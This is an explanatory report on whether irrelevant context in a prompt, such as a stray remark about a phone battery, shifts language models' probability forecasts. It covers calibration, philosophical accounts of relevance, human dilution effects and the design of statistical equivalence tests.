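# Irrelevant context and the stability of AI probability forecasts

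## How does a language model give a probability, and what would make it stable?

A probability forecast is a number from 0 to 1 that states how likely a future or unknown event is. Meteorologists and bookmakers have long made such forecasts, and people now also ask large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, for them. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) surveys such systems in finance, weather, health, energy and operations. These systems come near the accuracy of human crowds on some sets of questions, but according to *AI forecasting in 2026*, claims that they equal the best human forecasters have not yet been rigorously tested.

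A model's prompt, the text it receives before it answers, nearly always contains more than the question. It may include a date, a role for the model to play or a remark about the person asking. Only some of this text is relevant to the event being forecast. In this report, a forecast is stable if the irrelevant text does not change it.

In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) showed models a stock's last 60 daily returns, scaled to have a standard deviation of one, without naming the company. They then asked for the probability that the next trading day's return would fall in a given range, such as below −1. In another version of the question, they inserted a note from the person requesting the forecast: "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way." They asked each question in a separate session, so no answer could draw on an earlier one.

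If the model answers 0.15 without the note, it should also answer 0.15 with it. The charge of a stranger's phone does not affect the stock, and nobody has reason to think that the two move together, so learning about it is no reason to revise the forecast. If E is the event, I the information about the stock and B the battery remark, then P(E | I, B) = P(E | I). This requirement, that a forecast stay the same when only irrelevant context changes, is called invariance. A forecast can meet it and still be badly wrong. Models do not always meet the requirement. In the experiment, stray remarks made the forecasts of GPT-OSS-120B, a model that OpenAI released for anyone to run, less consistent with one another.

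### From prompt to number

Xu and colleagues define the forecasting task as estimating P(Z = 1 | I_t), where Z is 1 if the event happens and 0 if not, and I_t is the information available before the forecast is due at time t. The simplest system prompts a model once and gets a probability back. A forecasting agent searches for news, adds what it finds to its context, may run a calculation, and repeats these steps until it gives a probability.

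A language model writes its answer one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. It computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, based on all the text so far. Software turns the scores into probabilities, draws one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Many current models write out their reasoning before they give the answer. A final forecast of "0.15" is therefore generated text, and it differs from the probabilities used to choose tokens. For example, a model might have a 90% probability of writing "0.15".

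In the formula, the forecast depends only on the question and admissible information about it, whereas a language model's forecast depends on every token in the prompt. The procedure has no built-in step that keeps a remark about a phone battery from affecting a forecast of stock returns, so the model will disregard the remark only if it has learned to.

A prompt has several authors, and the person asking often sees only a part of it.

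| Part of the prompt | Who supplies it | What it may hold |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's text | The company that runs the model | Current date, the date where the model's knowledge ends, available tools, rules of conduct |
| Instructions | The developer of an application, or a researcher | A role such as "You are a probabilistic forecaster", the form of the answer |
| User message | The person asking | The question, background, stray remarks |
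| Tool results | Search engines, calculators, databases | News articles, figures |

Names for these parts vary. In the format OpenAI (2025) published for the gpt-oss models, the "system message" contains the date and technical settings, while a "developer message" contains what most people call the system prompt. The format also keeps the reasoning in a separate channel from the final answer, so an application can show users only the answer.

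A forecasting prompt can contain much more than the question. Benjamin Wilson, an engineer at the forecasting platform Metaculus, published the standard prompt used as the control in tests of other prompts. It casts the model as a professional forecaster in a job interview, then supplies the question, its background, the exact criteria for deciding the outcome, a research assistant's findings and today's date. Before answering, the model must write down how much time is left, what happens if nothing changes, and one scenario each for "No" and "Yes". The prompt also includes a reminder that the world mostly changes slowly, and it requires the last line to read "Probability: ZZ%". The research should affect the forecast, but there is no obvious reason why the job interview should.

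Askers have the least control over the provider's text. Anthropic's *System prompts* explains that the company's Claude apps add such a text to the start of every conversation, but developers who use the model through its programming interface do not get it. Anthropic's system prompt for Claude Fable 5.1 (2026) runs to thousands of words, many on subjects unrelated to forecasting, such as song lyrics, and has a slot for the current date. It also mentions optional features, including a memory drawn from past chats and personal preferences about tone. Anthropic publishes only one version, which applies to some of the chats with web search turned off. When the programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics*, asked the model about a rule missing from that version, its output described further blocks of text about memory, past chats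 and web search. A model's account of its own prompt is weak evidence, but this one fits with what Anthropic says about unpublished versions. Two people who type the same question into the same app may well be sending different prompts.

When someone compares a model's forecasts under two contexts, something else in the prompt may have changed as well. In August 2026 a developer reported an example on OpenAI's forum, under the title *Hosted web_search tool injects a UTC "current date" into the model context*. A short request came to 61 tokens, and the model gave the right date. With the web search tool attached but never used, the same request came to 4,497 tokens, and the model gave the next day's date, because the added text stated the date in universal time and overrode the developer's own. In *OpenAI injecting a date into the prompt breaks evaluations*, another developer told several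 models to behave as though it were 6 February 2026. GPT-5.2 complied, but GPT-5 mini answered 12 February. Both are individual bug reports about particular products.

### Sampling noise

Identical prompts can also produce different answers, because the software draws each token at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. If a token has score s, its probability is proportional to exp(s/T), where T is the temperature. At T = 1 the software uses the model's probabilities unchanged. As T falls, the draw increasingly favours the highest-scoring token, and at zero the software always takes that token. Andrews and Sarkar set the temperature to 1 where they could, but the services they used to reach the GPT-5.6 and Claude models did not let them choose it.

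The amount of noise depends on the model and the task. In the stock experiment, 95% of GPT-OSS-120B's answers were identical across five passes. *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (2026), which had models forecast whether late-stage cancer trials would be completed, found a typical standard deviation of about 2 percentage points between runs. *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026) ran a forecasting system five times on 50 questions from the prediction market Polymarket and found that its forecasts varied by about 4 points on average, and by 10 points or more on about 5% of questions.

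Averages like these can hide erratic behaviour. Judged by its typical figure alone, the Chinese model DeepSeek looks about as steady as the other models in the cancer study. Over six runs, 43% of its forecasts never changed, but for 21% of the trials its answer jumped between 0 and 100%. Shares of variance can also mislead. *CFOs Meet LLMs* (2026) asked for each of 6,075 forecasts three times and attributed about 96% of the total variance to differences between the cases. This shows that repeated answers stay close compared with the spread of the cases, but more varied cases would raise the figure even if each forecast were just as noisy.

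Setting the temperature to zero removes the random draw but does not guarantee identical answers. One cause is rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which numbers are added can change the result. With three significant digits, 1000 + 4 rounds to 1000, and adding another 4 gives 1000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1000 + 8 rounds to 1010. When two candidate tokens have almost equal scores, a difference like this can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer is then based on that token.

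Rounding alone would not make results vary if the computer always added numbers in the same order. According to *The Token Not Taken* (2026), which draws on work by the company Thinking Machines Lab, it often does so for a given set of requests. But servers handle requests from many users in batches whose size varies with traffic, and the batch size can change the order of addition. Thinking Machines Lab, in a passage that Willison quotes, calls this varying load the main reason nearly all such services give differing results. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) removed this cause by sending every request alone, and studied another. Servers save time by reusing stored computations for text they have already processed, which changes how much of the prompt they compute at once.

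Engineers can make the arithmetic independent of the batch, but doing so slows the server. In a test in *LLM-42* (2026), a single request that needed repeatable output forced the whole batch onto slower routines and cut the server's throughput by 56%. *LLM-42* suggests that this slowdown may be why such methods are still used mainly for debugging and verification.

For the phone battery, one pair of answers is therefore weak evidence that the context changed the forecast. If each answer has a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, the difference between two independent answers has a standard deviation of about 2.8 points (2 × √2), so a change from 0.15 to 0.18 could easily be noise. The context shift is the part of the difference between forecasts under two contexts that random variation between samples doesn't explain, so measuring it requires repeated answers under both contexts.

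### Calibration and the Brier score

A forecaster is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often the events happen. For example, about 70% of the events it gives a 70% chance should happen. One event isn't enough to check calibration, because a 70% forecast is compatible with either outcome.

The Brier score is a measure of accuracy that combines calibration with something else. It is the mean squared difference between the forecasts and the outcomes, with 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that did not. Lower is better. Here is the calculation for five made-up questions:

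| Question | Forecast | Outcome | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 1 | 0.01 |
| B | 0.8 | 1 | 0.04 |
| C | 0.6 | 0 | 0.36 |
| D | 0.3 | 0 | 0.09 |
| E | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 |

The differences sum to 0.51, and dividing by five gives a Brier score of 0.102. A forecaster who answered 0.5 every time would score 0.25. Most of the loss here comes from question C.

A forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. If an event has probability q and the forecaster states p, the expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which simplifies to (p − q)² + q(1 − q). Only the first term depends on the forecast, and it is zero when p equals q. Statisticians call a score with this property proper. Xu and colleagues note that proper scores reward sharpness as well as calibration, where sharp forecasts are close to 0 or 1 when the evidence allows. If three quarters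 of all trials reach completion, a forecaster who says 0.75 for every trial is calibrated but does not distinguish trials that are likely to finish from those that are not.

In the cancer study, for example, Claude's forecasts were too pessimistic on average. They averaged 65.8%, but 75.4% of the trials reached completion. Claude still beat the Brier score of 0.193 that came from forecasting the overall completion rate for every trial, because it separated the trials that reached completion from those that didn't well enough to make up for its pessimism. DeepSeek answered exactly 0 or 100% for 85% of trials and scored 0.223, which was worse than using the completion rate.

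### Coherence and stability

Coherence concerns how a set of forecasts fits together. The simplest rule is that the probabilities of an event and its complement (the event's not happening) must sum to 1. Suppose a model, asked in separate sessions, gives 0.62 for a stock rising tomorrow and 0.45 for its not rising, which sum to 1.07. A bettor could sell a ticket on each outcome at these prices, with the winning ticket paying 1. The bettor would take in 1.07, pay out 1 whatever the stock did, and keep 0.07. Coherent forecasts allow no such guaranteed gain. Andrews and Sarkar measure incoherence by the size of this gain per unit staked, here 0.035, and call it arbitrage profit. They also point out that coherent forecasts can be inaccurate, since a forecaster who was certain that every stock would rise by exactly 150% would be perfectly coherent.

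Stability is how closely a model's forecasts agree when it is asked the same question in two different contexts. It can be measured without knowing the outcome, whereas calibration compares forecasts with outcomes. Coherence is whether forecasts of different events are logically consistent with each other.

Instability matters in practice because different users put questions to these models with no shared context. Andrews and Sarkar asked about one event per session to mimic this. Suppose two neighbours face the same risk of a flood that would cost each of them 1,000 dollars, and full insurance costs 200 dollars. Going by expected cost alone, the insurance is worth buying if the chance of a flood is above 20%. One neighbour asks a model and gets 18%, while the other asks the same question, mentions a phone battery, and gets 23%. If they follow these forecasts, only the second buys insurance,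 and neither can notice the inconsistency because they don't see each other's answers.

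## When is a piece of context irrelevant to a forecast?

The phone battery was an easy case. Other contexts are harder to judge, and a test of stability has little value if the added text should have changed the forecast. The condition given earlier for the battery remark can be stated for any context. Let A be the event, K everything the forecaster already knows, and E the added context. E is irrelevant to A, given K, if

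P(A | E, K) = P(A | K)

### The definition and its sources

The economist John Maynard Keynes gave this definition in 1921. The philosopher Bowles, who criticises it, calls it the "received" definition. It implies that if E is irrelevant, the denial of E is irrelevant too, because P(A | K) is a weighted average of the probability of A if E is true and the probability of A if E is false. If one of these equals the average, the other must too.

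Keynes noticed that relevant facts can cancel each other out. Suppose a message says that a company has won a large order and that its main factory has burned down. The whole message might leave the probability of a profit unchanged, although either half alone would change it. Keynes therefore preferred a stricter definition of irrelevance, which also requires that nothing the forecaster can newly infer from E changes the probability of A.

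Taken literally, that would make almost any remark count as relevant. The statement "the battery is at 70%" implies that either the battery is at 70% or the stock will fall. If the stock has a 15% chance of falling and the battery, independently, has a 1% chance of being at 70%, then learning only this "either-or" statement would raise the chance of a fall to about 95% (0.15 / 0.1585). A tester can keep the useful part of the idea by checking each statement in the added text separately.

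The simple definition also has trouble with evidence that supports a forecast without changing it. Someone who knows nothing about a coin gives heads a probability of 0.5, and still gives 0.5 after seeing 500 heads in 1,000 tosses. By the simple definition the tosses were irrelevant, yet they gave the forecaster a much better basis for the number. The philosopher Karl Popper used a paradox of this kind against Keynes. O'Donnell, in *Keynes's Weight of Argument and Popper's Paradox of Ideal Evidence*, argues that a small addition to Keynes's definitions avoids it. The simple definition is enough for testing stability, because the number should stay the same whether the context adds support or has no bearing on the forecast.

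A forecaster could satisfy invariance by ignoring all context, including the news. Doing so would violate a second principle, the requirement of total evidence, which is that a forecaster should use all the relevant evidence available. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* traces the famous statement of this principle to a 1950 book by the philosopher Rudolf Carnap. In a later paper, *Inductive Logic and Science*, Carnap called the sentence "The probability that it will rain tomorrow is 1/5" incomplete until the speaker adds the evidence it refers to.

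In *The requirement of total evidence*, Schurz (2025) illustrates the requirement with a barometer. In a sunny region, the chance of rain tomorrow is 20%. It is 95% if the barometer has fallen and 15% if not. Carrying an umbrella is worth 3 units if it rains and −1 if it doesn't, and leaving it at home is worth 0. At a 20% chance of rain, carrying it has an expected value of 0.2 × 3 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.2, so it is better to leave it at home. After the barometer falls, the expected value is 0.95 × 3 − 0.05 × 1 = 2.8. These figures imply that the barometer falls before one day in 16, so a person who checks it and carries the umbrella only after a fall gains 0.175 units a day on average. If the barometer were irrelevant, the chance of rain would be 20% whatever the reading, and there would be no gain from checking it.

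The statistician I. J. Good proved that free evidence never lowers the expected value of the best decision, provided the decision-maker updates correctly. A forecaster that changes its answer when someone mentions an irrelevant detail, such as a phone, is not updating correctly, so extra text can make its forecasts worse.

### Different descriptions of the same event

Decision theory has a related requirement, also called invariance, that equivalent descriptions of a problem lead to the same choice. For example, "90 of 100 patients survive" and "10 of 100 patients die" describe the same operation. In *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, Tversky and Kahneman (1986) considered this requirement essential to rational choice, but found that people obey it when they can easily see that it applies and often violate it otherwise.

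Probability judgments can depend on how an event is described. "The minister will leave office this year" and "the minister will leave office this year through resignation, dismissal, illness or any other cause" describe the same event. Tversky and Koehler (1994) report in *Support Theory* that spelling out the ways an event can happen raises its judged probability, and that spelling out the alternatives to it lowers that probability.

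The list of causes is irrelevant by the definition, because a perfectly logical forecaster would already have considered them all, so the list adds nothing to K. But real forecasters overlook things. Schurz points out that people estimate a probability by recalling some facts that seem relevant, and a reminder can bring back one they had missed. The reminder in Wilson's forecasting prompt that the world mostly changes slowly may work this way. If a forecast changes after a reminder, the forecaster may have failed to use something it knew. That is a different fault from reacting to a phone battery, and the change may well improve the forecast.

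### Why relevance depends on what the forecaster knows

Whether a text is relevant depends on the question and on K. Today's date is irrelevant to whether a fair die will land on six, but it can greatly change the forecast for "Will the government fall by 31 December?" If a government still in power has a 2% chance of falling each month, the forecast should be about 20% with eleven months left and 2% with one month left. But if the prompt already gives the number of months left, the date may add little.

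Keynes gave a similar example. The colour of the balls in an urn is normally no reason to expect one ball rather than another to be drawn. But colour matters a great deal if the black balls are iron, the white ones are tin, and someone draws with a magnet.

Further knowledge can also make a relevant fact irrelevant. Schurz considers an employer who predicts how well job applicants will perform. An applicant's age or sex may be statistically related to performance, but only through qualities such as skill. Once the employer has assessed those qualities directly, age and sex add nothing. Philosophers say the direct causes "screen off" the indirect ones. A company's name may work like this in a stock forecast. It could add a lot of information when a model has only 60 anonymous returns, but would add less when the model already has a full description of the company.

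All this assumes that someone can say what K contains. Suppes (1966) doubted this in *Probabilistic Inference and the Concept of Total Evidence*. In his example, the probability that a man called Jones will live another fifteen years depends on whether we know that he is between 50 and 60 or that he is between 55 and 65. The standard solution is to combine the two facts, which put him between 55 and 60. But a forecaster who knows Jones personally may be unable to list everything they know about him. Suppes added that people forecast the weather all the time without listing their evidence.

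The problem is worse for a language model because nobody can list what it has retained from its training data. A tester therefore cannot calculate P(A | E, K) for a model and has to judge whether E is relevant. Keynes thought such judgments were unavoidable. The safest contexts for a test are those that would be irrelevant under any plausible K.

### Sorting the usual candidates

| Added text | Status | Reason |
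|---|---|---|
| "I had coffee this morning." | Irrelevant to almost any question | No plausible link to the event |
| "A random number generator produced 83." | Irrelevant by stipulation | The stated source has no connection with the event |
| The price of a bet on the event | Relevant | It reflects what traders know |
| The company's name, in a stock forecast | Relevant | It connects the question with other knowledge |
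| "My gut says it will go up," from an amateur | Disputed | Amateurs may know a little |
| "I'm really hopeful about this one." | Disputed | It depends on what the asker can observe |
| "You are a cautious insurance underwriter." | Disputed | It may be an instruction about how to answer |

Even coffee is relevant if the question is whether the asker will sleep well tonight. The random number's relevance depends on its stated source. The 83 may be evidence if the forecaster doubts that it is random, or if it comes from a reliable expert instead.

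A market price is relevant context, and it can be strong enough evidence to serve as the starting point for a forecast. *Forecasting Future Language* tells a model to treat the price as its initial probability and revise it based on other documents. A model that ignored the price to keep its forecasts stable would discard information.

Whether a disputed opinion is relevant depends on who holds it and what it is about. An asker who is hopeful about finishing their own thesis by June knows how much they have written, so the hope is evidence. The same person's hope that a large company's shares will rise is almost no evidence that they will. For a clear result, a tester should pair the opinion with an event the asker cannot influence or observe better than anyone else, and should still allow for a small effect.

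### A persona can be an instruction

Most context affects a forecast, if at all, as information about the event, but a persona (a role that the prompt tells the model to adopt) can also change the task. If a prompt tells a model to answer as a cautious underwriter, the model may report a higher chance of flooding because such a person would. It would then be following its instructions, even if its own estimate had not changed.

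The wording of the task determines which number a tester should expect:

| Wording | What the number should represent | Should the persona change it? |
|---|---|---|
| "What probability would a cautious underwriter give?" | A prediction of someone else's answer | Yes, if underwriters differ from the model |
| "Write in the style of an underwriter, but give your own best estimate." | The model's own forecast | No |
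| "You are a cautious underwriter. What is the chance of a flood?" | Unclear | The wording does not settle it |

If the forecast changes under the third wording, the model may be obeying the assigned role, so the change does not establish a failure of invariance. The tester can add an explicit instruction, for example that the role governs only tone and that the forecast should be as accurate as possible. If the forecast still changes, obedience is a much weaker explanation.

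Wilson's prompt is less ambiguous because a professional forecaster in a job interview would be expected to give the most accurate probability possible. The role might change the model's answer by making it work more carefully. Researchers could then use outcomes to check whether the forecasts had improved, but the job interview would still not be evidence about the event.

### Is everything an asker mentions evidence?

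People usually mention things for a reason. Someone who asks about flood risk and adds that their phone is at 4% may be telling the forecaster that the power is out. A defender of the model can therefore argue that no remark is completely irrelevant, because the asker's choice to mention something may bear on the event even if the content does not.

Research on human judgment gives this objection some support. *The conversational basis for the dilution effect* argues that people give weight to useless details partly because the norms of conversation lead them to assume that what they are told is relevant. In its experiment, participants judged a product more favourably after positive information than after negative information. Adding useless details reduced the difference.

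Bayes' rule shows how much such a remark could justify. Let M be the fact that the asker made the remark. Odds are the probability of an event divided by the probability that it does not happen, and the rule says:

odds of A after the remark = odds of A before it × P(M | A, K) / P(M | not A, K)

The last term, the likelihood ratio, compares how often people make the remark when the event is going to happen with how often they make it when it isn't. In the earlier example of two neighbours, a mention of a phone battery accompanied a rise in the forecast from 18% to 23%. This raised the odds from 0.220 to 0.299, which would be justified only if the likelihood ratio were about 1.36. People who were going to be flooded would have to be about 36% more likely to mention that their battery was at 70% than people who weren't, and it is hard to think of a reason why they would be.

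A tester can use the same calculation to set a limit in advance. If no one could reasonably defend a ratio outside the range from 1/1.05 to 1.05, a forecast of 18% may move to anywhere between 17.3% and 18.7%. Large changes can then no longer be justified by the objection, although the test now allows a very small change instead of none. The limit would need to be wider for an amateur's gut feeling than for a remark about coffee.

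Another reply is to choose the text at random and tell the forecaster so. If a coin flip decides whether the battery remark appears, the remark can't be a sign of a coming flood. The forecaster has to be told because one who doesn't know about the coin flip might still reasonably treat the remark as a hint. But the announcement draws attention to the text and makes the prompt less like an ordinary conversation, so a model might pass the announced test and still react to stray remarks from real users. The method also requires the model to treat the announcement as true, though it is only more text in the prompt.

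For opinions, a tester can keep the content fixed and change its source. One version of the prompt attributes the view to the asker, and the other attributes it to an unrelated person who is equally informed. Both versions contain the same evidence about the event, so any difference between the forecasts must come from who is said to hold the view. This comparison suits gut feelings and expressions of hope, whose content may deserve some weight.

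The objection is sound for many opinions, but it is weak for a mention of a battery at 70% that begins with "by the way", because that phrase signals a change of subject.

### How people respond to uninformative details

Psychologists have studied people's reactions to irrelevant details since the 1970s. They call a detail diagnostic if it helps to distinguish between the possible answers and nondiagnostic if it doesn't. The dilution effect is the tendency of nondiagnostic details to weaken the influence of diagnostic ones. Suppose a diagnostic detail justifies raising a probability from 0.5 to 0.6. Adding a nondiagnostic detail should leave it at 0.6, because that detail has a likelihood ratio of 1 and so doesn't change the odds. Someone who averaged the probabilities that each detail would justify alone, 0.6 and 0.5, would answer 0.55.

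In much of this research, people predicted someone's behaviour from a description, which makes it hard to know whether a detail is irrelevant to the prediction. Peters and Rothbart, in *Typicality Can Create, Eliminate, and Reverse the Dilution Effect*, offer a different explanation of the 1981 result by Nisbett, Zukier and Lemley. They argue that the added details made the person seem less typical of the category the prediction was based on. A hobby, for example, might make someone seem less like a typical engineer. Details that made the person seem more typical could strengthen the prediction. Irrelevant text might therefore push judgments in either direction, and averaging many cases could hide the effect.

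Tasks with coloured balls avoid this problem because the experimenter can state how likely each colour is under each possible answer, but their results conflict. Troutman and Shanteau found in 1977 that nondiagnostic samples moved judgments towards 0.5. In 2004, LaBella and Koehler failed to replicate the dilution effect when people revised their judgments step by step, and found that people mostly ignored neutral evidence. In *Inference, Not Dilution in the Dilution Effect*, participants saw simple visual stimuli and gave likelihood ratios directly, so the experimenters could examine each judgment as well as the order of the judgments.

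In *Fooling Yourself*, Albertazzi, Pin and colleagues (2026) had 379 people in a laboratory in Siena estimate which of two possibilities was true, at the start and after each of ten signals. One group read a story about thefts in a small town with two suspects, and their signals were clues. Each clue pointed to the real thief with probability 0.45, to the other suspect with probability 0.30, and to neither with probability 0.25. The experimenters told participants these figures, and a computer drew the signals at random. A clue that pointed to a suspect should therefore have multiplied the odds that this suspect was the thief by 1.5. A clue that pointed to neither should have changed nothing. The story's introduction gave an example of such a clue, in which an artist sketched both suspects and the portraits looked very much alike.

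A second group saw the same problem as draws from an urn, with white balls as the nondiagnostic signals. A third group read the story, but saw a message that there was no new information in place of each nondiagnostic clue. Participants earned more when their estimates had a smaller squared error, which gave them a financial reason to report what they believed.

| After a nondiagnostic signal | Story | Urn | Story with "no information" message |
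|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in the group | 128 | 139 | 112 |
| Average share of estimates revised | 76.3% | 63.6% | 61.7% |
| Average size of change, on a scale from 0 to 1 | 0.142 | 0.103 | 0.051 |
| Participants whose answers best fitted a rule of updating normally but resetting to 0.5 | 36.7% | 21.6% | 8.9% |

People often changed their estimates even when a message told them that nothing new had happened, but these changes were much smaller than those after a nondiagnostic clue, by about 0.09 on average. Some of the movement after a clue therefore comes from being asked again, much as a language model's answers vary when the prompt stays the same.

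Many of these changes were to exactly 0.5, even when the earlier estimate was far from it. This is more drastic than dilution because it discards all the earlier evidence. Albertazzi and colleagues then checked whether people returned to their earlier view when they saw the next diagnostic clue. Suppose someone at 0.8 resets to 0.5 and then sees another clue against the same suspect. A correct update from 0.8 gives about 0.86, while an update from 0.5 gives 0.6. In the story group, answers differed from what the earlier estimates implied by an average of 18.9 percentage points, in the direction of a fresh start from 0.5. They differed from the fresh-start prediction by 3.8 points, which was within the margin of error.

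There is strong evidence that clues cause more resets than the "no information" message, and weaker evidence that a story causes more resets than an urn. Significantly more people fitted the resetting rule in the story group than in the urn group, but when the researchers compared how often resets occurred at each level of accumulated evidence, the differences were not statistically significant.

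The cause is uncertain too. Albertazzi and colleagues discuss the possibility that an extra clue may make people suspect the stated probabilities leave out something relevant. Their payment rule pays the same amount for an answer of 0.5 whichever suspect is guilty, so 0.5 is a safe choice for someone who no longer trusts their estimate. The experiment did not measure whether people had such doubts.

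The researchers also simulated the effect of the resets over a longer series of signals. With resets at the story group's rate, half of the simulated people needed 74 signals or more to become 95% sure of either answer. The figure was 42 at the "no information" group's rate and 40 with perfect updating. Over 100 signals, resets raised the average Brier score above that of perfect updating by 0.088 at the story group's rate and by 0.008 at the "no information" group's rate. The researchers assumed that people would keep resetting at the rates seen in ten rounds.

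## How can invariance be turned into a test?

Invariance, P(A | E, K) = P(A | K), requires two probabilities to be exactly equal. A model whose answers vary at random can't meet that standard even when the prompt stays the same. Before collecting data, a tester therefore has to decide which property of the answers must match, how to measure a mismatch, and how large a mismatch to tolerate.

### What has to match?

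The strictest test requires every answer under one context to equal every answer under the other. This only makes sense for a model that always gives the same answer to the same prompt, because with any other model a mismatch may be sampling noise.

A more practical rule is to compare the mean answer to each question with and without the irrelevant remark. An average over many questions can hide shifts in opposite directions. If a remark raises half of the forecasts by 4 percentage points and lowers the other half by 4, the overall average stays the same. *Reasoning Capabilities and Invariability of Large Language Models* (2025) similarly points out that two models can each answer half of the questions correctly without agreeing on any of them.

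Two very different sets of answers can also have the same mean. Suppose a model always answers 50% without a remark, but with the remark it answers 0% half the time and 100% the other half. The mean is 50% in both cases, but someone who asks only once with the remark gets 0% or 100% instead of 50%.

A tester can compare the whole distributions of answers from two contexts with a permutation test, which *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025) applies to written answers. The tester pools the answers, repeatedly splits them at random into two groups, and counts how often these groups differ at least as much as the original two did. If this is rare, the context probably had an effect. Otherwise, the test has found no effect, but the distributions may still differ.

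With enough draws, a test of exact equality will detect even tiny effects of wording. Acharyya, Priebe and Helm (2025), in *Testing for LLM response differences*, asked a small Llama 3 model whether the statistician "RA Fisher" was great, and then asked about "R.A. Fisher". They drew 168,700 answers to each question. The model answered "Yes" 87.0% of the time without the dots and 94.8% of the time with them. (A caption in the paper words the second question as "Was he a great man?", so the dots may not have been the only change.)

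Acharyya and colleagues argue that users don't care about such differences. They propose that the user first list wordings that should be equivalent. The test then counts a new wording as different only if its share of "Yes" answers is far from the shares that the listed wordings produce. This requirement is weaker than invariance. If harmless rewordings already produce forecasts from 20% to 60%, a stray remark that moves the forecast by 30 points could pass.

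### Percentage points or log-odds?

Changes from 50% to 52% and from 1% to 3% are both 2 percentage points. For a homeowner who would lose 1,000 dollars in a flood, the first change raises the expected loss from 500 to 520 dollars, while the second triples it from 10 to 30 dollars.

The log-odds scale, which takes the natural logarithm of an event's odds, reflects this difference. Going from 50% to 52% adds 0.08 to the log-odds, and going from 1% to 3% adds 1.12, 14 times as much. The scale also fits the earlier argument about how far a remark could justify moving a forecast, because a given likelihood ratio adds the same amount to the log-odds whatever the starting forecast.

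However, forecasts of 0% and 100% have infinite log-odds, so the tester needs a rule such as treating 0% as 0.5%, and the result can depend heavily on that rule. If a model answers in whole percentages, the smallest possible step up from 1% doubles the forecast, which is a large change in log-odds. Percentage points avoid both problems. They also match the Brier score, where an error of 2 points worsens the expected score by the same amount at 1% as at 50%. A tester can report both scales but should say in advance which one will decide the result.

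### Choosing a margin

An ordinary significance test measures the evidence against the assumption that there is no difference. Finding no such evidence doesn't establish stability, because a test with few draws can miss a large shift. In a very large test, on the other hand, even an effect far too small to matter will come out as significant, as *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) points out about its own test of more than 11,000 paired trials.

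An equivalence test can provide evidence that the context shift is small. The tester chooses an equivalence margin, the largest shift to treat as negligible, and then runs two one-sided tests. The first is used to rule out a shift at or above the margin, and the second to rule out an equally large shift in the other direction. If the data rule out both, the tester declares the forecasts equivalent. At the usual 5% level, this amounts to checking that the whole 90% confidence interval for the shift lies inside the margin. The interval is 90% because each test allows a 5% error on its own side.

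A difference can be real and still fall within the margin. *NOLLI* (2026) gave language models the same kinds of puzzles in English and Korean, with a margin of 10 percentage points. Twelve models scored well enough to test. Four of them had detectably different scores in the two languages, but the differences were at most 4.8 points, so all 12 passed. *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) compared people's ratings of two models that adjust sound. The 90% interval for the difference ran from 0.002 to 0.229 on a five-point scale, which excluded zero but was inside the margin of 0.25.

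The result of an equivalence test can depend on the margin chosen. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) compared ten pairs of language model designs by their prediction error. Five pairs were equivalent at a margin of 0.02, and all ten were at 0.03. A tester who picks the margin after seeing the results can therefore often get the answer they prefer.

*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* avoids this problem by reporting the tightest margin the data support, which lets readers apply their own standard. This suits forecasts because people need different degrees of stability. In the earlier insurance example, where cover was worth buying above a 20% chance of a flood, a shift from 18% to 21% changes the decision, but a shift from 60% to 63% does not.

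### Designing the experiment

The basic design asks each question in several versions that differ in one element. For the stock forecasts, the versions could be:

| Version | Text added to the question | What the forecast should do |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | None | Serve as the baseline |
| Remark | "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way." | Stay the same |
| Filler | "I am using my old laptop, by the way." | Stay the same |
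| Relevant | "The company cut its profit forecast this morning." | Change |

The tester asks each version of the question many times, using a fresh session for each answer and preferably mixing the versions in random order. If the tester ran every trial without the remark on Monday and every trial with it on Friday, a model update during the week could look like an effect of the remark. The tester should also inspect the full prompt where possible, because changing one element can change others. In one case, attaching a search tool also altered the date in the prompt.

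The filler has the same length and position as the remark but contains no number. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, show why such a control matters. When they changed the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, the model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer 14.9% of the time. When they instead paraphrased one sentence, it changed its answer 14.1% of the time. The two rates were statistically indistinguishable, so the first would not by itself have shown gender bias.

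The amount of changed text also matters. On two of three questions about patients' care, raising the share of reworded text from 5% to 60% more than doubled the rate at which a small Llama model changed its answers, in one case from 6% to 14%. A long remark should therefore be compared with a filler of similar length.

Comparing the version with the remark to the plain version tests invariance, while comparing it to the filler version tests whether the remark's content matters or any added sentence would have had the same effect. Yang and colleagues found that 14 of 24 combinations of edit, medical question and model produced changes larger than sampling noise, but 12 of those 14 did not clearly exceed the effect of a paraphrase. Those 12 are poor evidence of a specific sensitivity to gender or style, but they may still be failures of invariance, because the model's answers changed when they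 shouldn't have. A language model wrote the paraphrases, and some may have changed the meaning slightly, which would make the comparison too lenient.

The relevant version checks whether forecasts move when they should. This check is needed because a model that answers 50% to everything passes every test of invariance. Yang and colleagues ran such a check by changing a patient's gender and then asking, "Is this patient male?" The smaller of two Llama models changed its answer 87% of the time and the larger one 96%. An experiment with false dates can include both relevant and irrelevant changes by asking some questions with deadlines and some without.

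To find out how far the results apply to other questions, the tester should treat the question as the unit of analysis. Suppose a test has 100 questions, with 20 draws per question in each context. Repeated answers to the same question have a standard deviation of 5 points, and the true shift varies between questions with a standard deviation of 4 points. Treating all 2,000 draws per context as independent gives the average shift a standard error (the typical error of an estimate) of 0.16 points. The correct figure is 0.43, because the remark may affect other questions differently. Unlimited draws would only reduce it to 0.40, so adding questions helps more than adding draws.

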